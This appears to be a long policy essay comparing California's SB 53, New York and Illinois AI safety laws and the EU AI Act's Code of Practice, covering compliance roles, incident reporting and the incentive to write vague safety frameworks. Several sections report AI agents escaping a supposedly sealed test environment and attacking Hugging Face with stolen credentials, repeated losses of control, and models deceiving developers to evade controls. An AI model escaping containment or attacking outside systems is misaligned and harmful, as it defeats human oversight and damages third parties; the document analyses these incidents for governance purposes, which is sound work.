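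A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of the company using its own models internally. It concerns catastrophic risks, which the act defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

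The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much third parties were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

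Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries.

Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on what they have done to anyone who reports through it. Winshell (2025), in *California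 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. A product engineer who happens to see an alarming result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The two uneasy testers in the biology case would probably qualify, because testing is their job. But their team broke no rule, and they only suspect a danger. To go to the Attorney General, they would need "reasonable cause" to believe the danger is real and substantial. The internal channel requires only good faith, so it is the safer way to report a suspicion.

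Large developers that break their own framework, fail to report an incident or mislead the public about their compliance face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

Compliance officers gain a good deal from the act because it turns a safety framework that used to belong to the research department into a legal obligation, with deadlines to track and public statements to verify. Risk managers gain less. The framework has to describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release, but the act sets no penalty for a poor review as long as the company follows its framework and describes the result honestly.

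### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, becoming the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

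| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
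| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |

The information about New York's fines comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and that about Illinois's fines comes from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

Levi and colleagues call the result an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. The second description fits the main duties better, since a developer can write one framework and report every incident by the earliest deadline.

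New York differs most in who will interpret the law. Its Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, and a new office there can make rules for AI developers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office uses that power to specify what a framework must contain, developers will have less freedom to choose their own obligations. The office would also be the closest thing in the United States to a bank supervisor for AI, though there is no sign yet that it will examine developers on a fixed cycle.

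### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking a framework that the developer writes itself. The act lists the topics the framework must cover but sets no minimum for any test or safeguard. Suppose the developer in the biology case is revising its policy, and the testers want to require search tools and ten attempts per task. A lawyer suggests "appropriate testing methods" instead.

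Under the testers' wording, anyone with the logs can show that a team made nine attempts. Under the lawyer's wording, the Attorney General would have to prove that plain prompts were inappropriate, and the developer would call an expert who disagreed. Both versions address the required topic, but the lawyer's removes a way to lose a case and has no legal disadvantage, so a company that looks only at legal risk will choose it. The company's compliance reports will then look better because there is less to breach.

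The fines alone are a weak reason to write vague rules. Suppose the developer launches six models a year, would break a precise rule on one launch in ten, and the Attorney General learns of half the violations. At the maximum fine of $1 million each, the expected cost is $300,000 a year. If vague wording makes nine in ten of those cases impossible to prove, it saves $270,000, or about a twentieth of 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework. If a precise promise won customers who added profit equal to 0.1 percent of revenue, that profit would exceed the savings from vague wording.

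Lawyers still have reasons to be cautious. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so if a team makes nine attempts instead of ten on each of 200 tasks, the maximum fine might be $1 million for one violation or $200 million for 200. A proven breach could also help investors or customers in other lawsuits. And the company will blame its lawyer for a breach, but is unlikely to credit the lawyer with sales that came from a reputation for care.

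The act also makes no exception for a company that breaks its framework for a good reason, though it excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A team that replaces the prescribed test with a harder one has therefore failed to comply, although the severity of the violation limits the fine. A lawyer would sensibly add "or a more demanding test" to the rule, which allows the substitution without weakening the requirement.

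Vague rules and weak rules are therefore different problems, as four ways to write the biology rule show.

| Wording | Can an outsider prove a breach? | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task, with plain prompts | Yes, from the logs | Little |
| Search tools and ten attempts per task | Yes, from the logs | Good until attackers find better methods |
| Appropriate testing methods | Hardly ever | Whatever the team decides to do |
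| Tests that come close to what a skilled attacker could achieve | Yes, if an expert repeats the test and scores much higher | Good, even as methods change |

A cautious lawyer would be happy with the first or third wording. Counting precise promises would flag only the third, because the first is precise.

Vague wording also weakens the whistleblower rules. If a framework specifies how many attempts a test requires, a tester who sees a colleague skip one has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework, and therefore the law. If the framework asks only for appropriate methods, the tester has to argue that the danger itself is substantial.

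SB 53 discourages loose or vague safety frameworks in two ways. A company that loosens its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days of the change, so critics will notice. A company with a vague framework also cannot mislead the public about how strictly it manages risk. But no official has to approve a change, so a developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the new version the next day, and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

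### Has the wording changed?

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, the clearest loosening of a safety framework since the law began to apply. This is what we would expect if the risk of fines gives companies a reason to loosen their own rules. But Anthropic did not cite fear of fines, and both it and OpenAI had already loosened their frameworks in the spring of 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill.

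Other changes, such as Google DeepMind's lower danger thresholds and Anthropic's more specific threshold for automated AI research, went the opposite way. A few revisions in both directions are not enough evidence that the law made frameworks vaguer.

Companies can also split their promises between two documents instead of weakening them. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the Frontier Compliance Framework counts as its framework under SB 53, the Attorney General cannot fine Anthropic for breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy, though false claims about following that policy could still be unlawful. Splitting the promises lets a company aim higher than it is willing to guarantee, but also shields the more ambitious promises from enforcement.

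A better test would take the twelve companies that had published frameworks before September 2025 and compare each framework with the version in force a year later. Two readers who did not know the dates would mark each promise as checkable or not, and as demanding or not. If each framework were equally likely to become more or less checkable, ten or more would become less checkable only about 2 percent of the time. Even if ten or more did, the test would not isolate the effect of California's law, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

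In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed the accusation. A year earlier, the group could only have embarrassed the company. Now OpenAI can be fined for a breach if the commitment is in the framework it publishes under SB 53. The group can't bring that case itself, so the outcome depends on whether the Attorney General thinks the commitment is worded clearly enough to win the case.

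### How much detail to ask for

California's lawmakers deliberately let companies write their own safety rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Governments that regulate early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check and use to write better laws.

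*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

On this reasoning, a vague framework is a bigger failure than a mistaken one. If a company writes that ten attempts are enough, the state learns something when that proves wrong, whereas a promise to use "appropriate methods" gives the state nothing to verify and leaves it trusting the company. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make at the start, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. They expect these choices to affect how the state manages risk for years.

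The rationale implies that the rules should be at least detailed enough for an outsider with access to the company's records to tell whether it kept each important promise. The fourth wording in the table would meet this standard without locking the company into the same methods for a year.

Companies can reasonably object that a published list of tests would help attackers, but SB 53 lets them write a detailed framework and redact parts of the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A developer that redacts anything must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

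The state will also need people who can read these documents, but companies and governments are evidently hiring from the same small group. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works at the California Office of Emergency Services.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much danger can fall outside a law like this. OpenAI was testing experimental models in what it thought was a sealed environment. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face and announced it on 21 July.

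OpenAI may not have had to report the escape under SB 53. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack by a model could also count if it caused harm from a catastrophic risk, but those risks involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Finally, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the escape fits that description. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those cases probably fall outside the definition too, although they are the near misses from which a risk manager would learn most.

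California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful as well as deceptive practices, so the state could still argue under it that OpenAI broke SB 53. The older laws offer broader remedies than SB 53, which provides only for fines. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them.

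In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure test environments and constant monitoring, then failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. A company that had promised less would be harder to sue on this ground. Deception law therefore already gave company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, and SB 53 strengthened that reason.

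In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. This claim rests on the danger rather than on a broken promise, so if a court accepts it, a carefully vague framework will not protect a developer. The court would have to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the company. If the claim succeeds, the legal department will have its own reason to want good risk management.

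OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. These steps are relevant to what a judge should order now, but they do not address the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false.

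The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI cooperated. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The court can settle this dispute more easily than most of the case, because it can look at what OpenAI handed over.

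### A voluntary commitment and a proposed minimum

In September 2026 the White House and several leading developers took a softer approach with the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which has no enforcement mechanism. It calls for internal controls, a board committee and outside audits, similar to the three lines model that banks use. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

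The commitment could matter more in California than its signatories intended. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If most leading developers have agreed to a board committee and outside audits, a company that wants neither will have to explain its approach. A company that writes them into its framework must follow them or risk a fine.

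In August, OpenAI itself called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November, two days after California sued OpenAI, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, limits on AI that improves itself, and a power to shut down systems in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

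Baseline standards would address the incentive directly, because a company could not lower them by writing weaker rules for itself. No California law currently sets a standard that a model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The state relied on company-written frameworks because evidence was limited, and it would have to write a standard with the same limited evidence. It could start with a few requirements that are unlikely to become outdated, such as tests that use the tools an attacker would have. Moses also expects federal resistance, since a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

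### What would show whether the law helps

A developer whose revenue crosses the $500 million threshold becomes legally required to publish and follow a safety framework. If such developers already had voluntary frameworks, researchers could check whether their promises became vaguer in the year they became enforceable, while the promises of companies that stayed below the threshold did not. Comparing states will not help much, because the same few companies operate in all of them and will probably use one framework everywhere.

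The published justifications for rule changes are a second source of evidence. Suppose developers loosen 20 rules over two years. If 15 of the old rules would have delayed a model released within two months of the change, the companies are probably changing rules to avoid breaking them. If only two would have caused a delay, the changes look more like routine updates.

Neither comparison measures danger. An outside laboratory could come closer by running random repeat tests at all developers every year, like those a board committee could order at one company. If the laboratory's scores average 15 points higher than developers' own in the law's first year and five points higher in its third, developers are testing harder. If the gap grows to 25 points while compliance reports keep finding no breach, the law has made those reports more reassuring than they should be.

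California's first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, due in 2027, will be harder to interpret. Few reports could mean that little went wrong, that the definitions exclude most near misses, or that staff are afraid to report. As with a developer's own findings, what the reports are about will be more useful than how many there are, provided that the anonymised summaries include this information.

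Lawyers will probably pay most attention to the first fine. If the Attorney General penalises a developer for replacing a test prescribed in its framework with a harder one, other companies will remove prescribed tests from their frameworks. If the first case is against a developer whose framework is too vague to count as one, other companies will have a reason to write promises specific enough to check.

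## Organizing compliance with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

California lets developers decide how demanding their own safety rules are. The EU's AI Act gives them less freedom, because a regulator can find that a developer has not reduced its risks enough, regardless of what the developer promised. The Act also covers routine matters such as copyright, so a developer has to divide the work between staff who can complete documents and staff who can assess risks.

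### Which duties need risk judgment

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

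The duties in the table come mostly from a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The Act does not assign these duties to particular staff, so the last column is a suggestion.

| Duty | Who has it | Who could lead the work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | All providers, with an exemption for some free open-source models | Compliance, with facts from engineers |
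| Copyright policy | All providers | Compliance and legal |
| Public summary of the training data | All providers | Compliance |
| Authorised representative in the EU | Providers based outside the EU | Compliance |
| Notice to the European Commission that a model qualifies | Systemic risk only | Compliance |
| Testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Systemic risk only | Risk management |
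| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Systemic risk only | Risk management |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | Systemic risk only | Both |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | Systemic risk only | Security staff and risk management |

The Commission supplies a template for the training-data summary, so a compliance officer can check whether the company has filled it in and ask engineers whether it is accurate. Deciding whether a 20 percent chance of a dangerous model is acceptable takes judgment that a template cannot replace. Incident reporting needs both kinds of work because someone has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report and someone has to check whether the report was filed on time.

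### Dates, fines and the simplification package

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

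The Commission can also take a model off the market. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would cost a developer only its European sales of that model, but the risk of one gives control staff a stronger argument against a launch than the risk of a small fine does.

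The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, left the duties for general-purpose AI models on schedule. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, from 2 December 2026. A developer that sells both models and finished products therefore has more time to prepare any high-risk products, but not its models.

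### The Code of Practice

The main duty in Article 55 is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

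Of the Code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright concern Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

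This chapter requires a company to have a safety framework with measurable danger levels, including at least one that its model has not reached. The framework must outline the safeguards for each level and estimate when a future model will pass the highest level reached so far. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI had not specified how it would respond at that level. The chapter would have required at least an outline of that response, though an outline might not have settled which work had to stop.

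Under the chapter, the company must assess the framework's adequacy and its own adherence to it once a year, or sooner if something has undermined the framework. To assess adequacy, the company considers whether the framework suits the risks its models pose now and will probably pose over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it lists every departure from the framework since the last assessment and gives the reasons. A team that replaced a weak test with a harder one could therefore explain the change, whereas in California the same departure is a violation unless the framework allows it.

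The chapter also reduces the incentive to write weak rules by setting a minimum for testing. Testers must try at least as hard as the attackers the company is worried about, and they must use the tools the model will probably have in normal use. In the biology case, the plain prompts broke no company policy, but a compliance officer could probably report them as a breach of the Code. The officer would still need a technical colleague, because the chapter requires "state-of-the-art" methods and only a specialist knows what those are.

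Before launch, the company must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the risk is acceptable, what could invalidate that explanation, and how the company decided to go ahead. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. These samples could matter more than pages of description, because an examiner who read five from the biology test would see plain prompts and no searches.

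Deadlines for reporting a serious incident run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by the model;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

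The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Four roles and three lines

The Code comes closest to setting out an organisational structure in its commitment on responsibility, which separates four roles. These roles fit the three lines model that banks use.

| Role | Work | Suggested holder | Place in the three lines model |
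|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to incidents | Heads of research or product | First line |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners, watches what they do and assesses risks | A chief risk officer or similar executive | Second line |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the company's processes are adequate | Head of internal audit, with outside help | Third line |
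| Oversight | Supervises the whole process | A board committee or another independent body | The board, which sits above the lines |

A company that follows all four suggestions can presume it has met this part of the Code. It may instead divide the work in another way that suits its structure, but then it has to defend its choice if the AI Office asks.

The most demanding suggestion is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research or product development. OpenAI could not rely on the presumption if it gave this role to Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for research. Nor could Anthropic if it gave the role to Jared Kaplan and he is still its chief science officer. Both companies may have named somebody else to the AI Office in the full documents, which are not public.

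The chapter separates risk staff from research but not from compliance. A chief compliance officer could hold the support role and would then have to conduct risk assessments. This might work if the officer has engineers on staff. If the officer has only lawyers, the company could have the prescribed roles on its organisation chart but nobody in the second line able to challenge a test result.

Managers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under the chapter, test teams need access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat a test, and usually at least 20 business days. Each team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger, for example through a doctorate or three years of relevant work.

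The requirements on risk culture are softer. A company must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the chapter's examples include leaders explaining the framework to staff, pay and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, managers acting on internal reports, and no punishment for employees who take reasonable concerns to the authorities. Anonymous surveys can show whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, but an average can mislead, because even if 90 percent of employees feel comfortable, the other 10 percent may include the testers with concerns.

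### One release, step by step

Suppose the developer in the biology case has signed the Code, filled the four roles as the chapter suggests, and is about to release its first model with systemic risk. The Code sets most of the deadlines but lets each company decide who signs off, so the approvals below are one reasonable arrangement.

| Time | Who does the work | Who approves it | What the AI Office receives |
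|---|---|---|---|
| 22 weeks before launch | Compliance officer, using computing figures from research | General counsel | Notice that the model qualifies |
| 18 weeks before | Chief risk officer drafts the framework with research and security staff | Board risk committee | The full framework, within five business days |
| During training | Testers run quick checks at agreed points | Head of research | Nothing routine |
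| Eight to four weeks before | Testers and outside evaluators run the full tests | Chief risk officer | Nothing yet |
| Two weeks before | Head of research proposes the launch | Chief executive; the board committee if the risk officer objects | Nothing yet |
| Launch day | Risk staff write the Model Report; compliance staff check that it is complete | Chief risk officer and chief executive | The Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them |
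| Launch day | Compliance staff publish the training-data summary and finish the technical documentation | General counsel | The documentation, if it asks |
| Six months after | Risk staff update the Model Report | Chief risk officer | The update, if the model is still among the company's most capable and has changed |

The framework is due 18 weeks before launch because a company has four weeks to approve it after notifying the Commission. The company must also have the framework in place at least two weeks before launch, but this deadline matters only if it notifies the Commission late.

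During the full tests, the testers use search tools and allow several attempts, and the biology score rises from 41 to 52. The company must add a safety margin for anything the testers may have missed. It adds 5 points, which brings the score to 57, below the threshold of 60. The chief risk officer agrees that the risk is acceptable, though a margin of 10 would have led to the opposite conclusion. The Code requires a margin that suits the risk but lets the company choose the number.

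Internal audit does not approve anything in this sequence, but after the launch the auditors could check how the company chose the 5 points and whether anyone changed the figure after seeing the score.

The AI Office doesn't approve the launch either. The company must send it the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, so the regulator may not see a poor justification until launch day. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. It can therefore launch before the supporting documents are ready, as long as it has written down why the risk is acceptable.

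### Where lawyers and safety staff could disagree

Testers and lawyers might first disagree about what would make the company reconsider. The testers want the Model Report to name a specific condition, such as a new prompting method that adds three points to the score. The model would then score 55, which reaches the threshold once the 5-point margin is added. A lawyer would rather write "a material change in capabilities", because the company has to update the report once a listed condition occurs. The testers' wording is better for safety because it commits the company to that update and tells staff when to reconsider.

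Staff may also disagree about whether a later model needs outside testing. The company can skip this testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must have no other reason to think it is more dangerous. The legal and product departments may want to use the exemption to save time, while a tester may object that quick tests are the most likely to miss an ability.

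Incident reports are the hardest case. Suppose an unreleased model escapes its test environment and reaches the internet but does no detectable damage. Safety staff want to tell the AI Office because other developers' models might do the same. The lawyer objects that nobody was harmed and that the Act may not cover research. Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that understanding does not bind a court in California, where OpenAI is being sued over a similar escape.

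The AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, as Euractiv notes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a serious incident report that OpenAI filed although the Act may not have required it. But according to Euractiv, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

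A developer could settle some of these disputes in advance by letting either the chief risk officer or the compliance officer send a report without the other's agreement. This would produce some unnecessary reports, but with only a handful of incidents a year, they would be unlikely to overwhelm the AI Office as defensive filing overwhelmed US money-laundering investigators.

### Who signed

Most of the leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

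xAI's choice is the interesting one here. It accepted the chapter that demands the most risk judgment and rejected the two that mostly concern documents and copyright. It still has to obey Article 53, so its compliance staff have to find their own way to show that it does. Meta has to do this for both articles. A company that refuses the Code may therefore need more lawyers than one that signs, because it has to defend its methods as well as its results.

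Developers have disclosed little about who does this work. OpenAI did not describe a team for the AI Act when it hired its chief compliance officer. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may never learn who holds the four roles.

Smaller developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code but also on SB 53. It shows that one document can serve both laws. A company could also copy it without having thought about its own risks.

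### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Until then, Mätzler had found the AI Office's supervision very cooperative.

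The two known recipients are OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission is investigating because their AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

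On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a fine against either company.

The main legal obstacle to applying the Act is that it exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. The Act might still apply because Article 55 covers risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, though this may refer only to models that a company later puts on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally, and the objections to them. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, and only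 the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

The division of labour between compliance and risk management depends heavily on whether the Act covers tests like one OpenAI ran in 2026. OpenAI saw its models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Under the Code, near misses like these can be a reason to reassess the whole framework immediately. If the Act covers such testing, a compliance officer could have insisted on that reassessment weeks before the July attack. Otherwise, only a risk manager could have recommended it, and management would have been free to ignore the advice.

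### Judgment or paperwork

The Code's defenders can point out that a company sets its own danger levels, chooses how to express its risk estimates and may use a better method than the one the Code describes. The company must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, which cannot be reduced to a checklist, and explain in its own words why a launch is acceptable.

The same text also supports the complaint about paperwork. A signatory needs a framework, a report for each model, a log of every change, and records that it keeps for ten years. It must also be able to justify its choice of methods. Yet it is allowed to describe a catastrophic risk as "moderate", or to rate it "unlikely" and "high impact". The result resembles the audit trail that Michael Power criticised at banks.

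I think the text allows either result, and that the outcome will depend largely on the AI Office's follow-up questions. If its staff ask why a heading is missing, developers will hire people who write good reports, but if they ask for more test samples and repeat some tests themselves, developers will need people who can find out what a model can do. The AI Office has the power to do both, and its question about test environments was a promising start, because developers can't answer it well with a policy document.

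The AI Office may have too few staff to keep this up. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years.

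Suppose the 36 people each work 220 days a year, only examining Model Reports. If ten companies each release three models a year and update each report once, the unit has 60 documents to examine and can spend 132 working days on each. That is enough for four people to repeat a 20-day test, with 52 days left for reading. If there were 300 models instead of 30, the unit would have about 13 days per document and could do little more than check that the sections are complete. The Commission has the power to raise the computing threshold. Doing so would exempt some models from the rules, but it would help leave the unit enough time to judge the content of the remaining reports.

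After a year or two, the AI Office could publish what companies changed in response to its questions. If 200 questions led companies to repeat 30 tests, strengthen ten safeguards and delay two launches, the Code would be improving risk management. The critics would be right if companies only sent longer documents.

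## What laboratory quality assurance could do for AI evaluations

The EU's AI Office can ask a developer for samples from its tests, but it doesn't have the staff to watch the tests. Drug and pesticide regulators had the same difficulty in the 1970s. They judged many products by studies that manufacturers paid private laboratories to run, and they usually saw only the finished reports. After one of the largest laboratories turned out to have falsified results, US regulators wrote rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which require each laboratory to have its own inspectors.

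### Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35 and 40 percent of all the tests done in private US laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*. In 1976, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors noticed on a routine visit that the laboratory's raw data did not match its reports on pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ordered an audit of every study the laboratory had done to support a pesticide's registration, according to *Testing fraud* (2005) by Monsanto, a chemical company that had used the laboratory. Monsanto repeated its studies of the weedkiller Roundup after auditors found some of them invalid.

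The FDA's audit found 71 percent of the laboratory's studies invalid, according to GM Free Scotland's *Bad laboratory practice* (2021). The EPA privately estimated that about 80 percent of the data in its own files was nonexistent, fraudulent or invalid, according to Common Dreams' *“Poison Papers” Snapshot* (2017). Both accounts come from critics of the chemical industry, and "invalid" covers careless work as well as fraud. In 1983 a court convicted three men from the laboratory.

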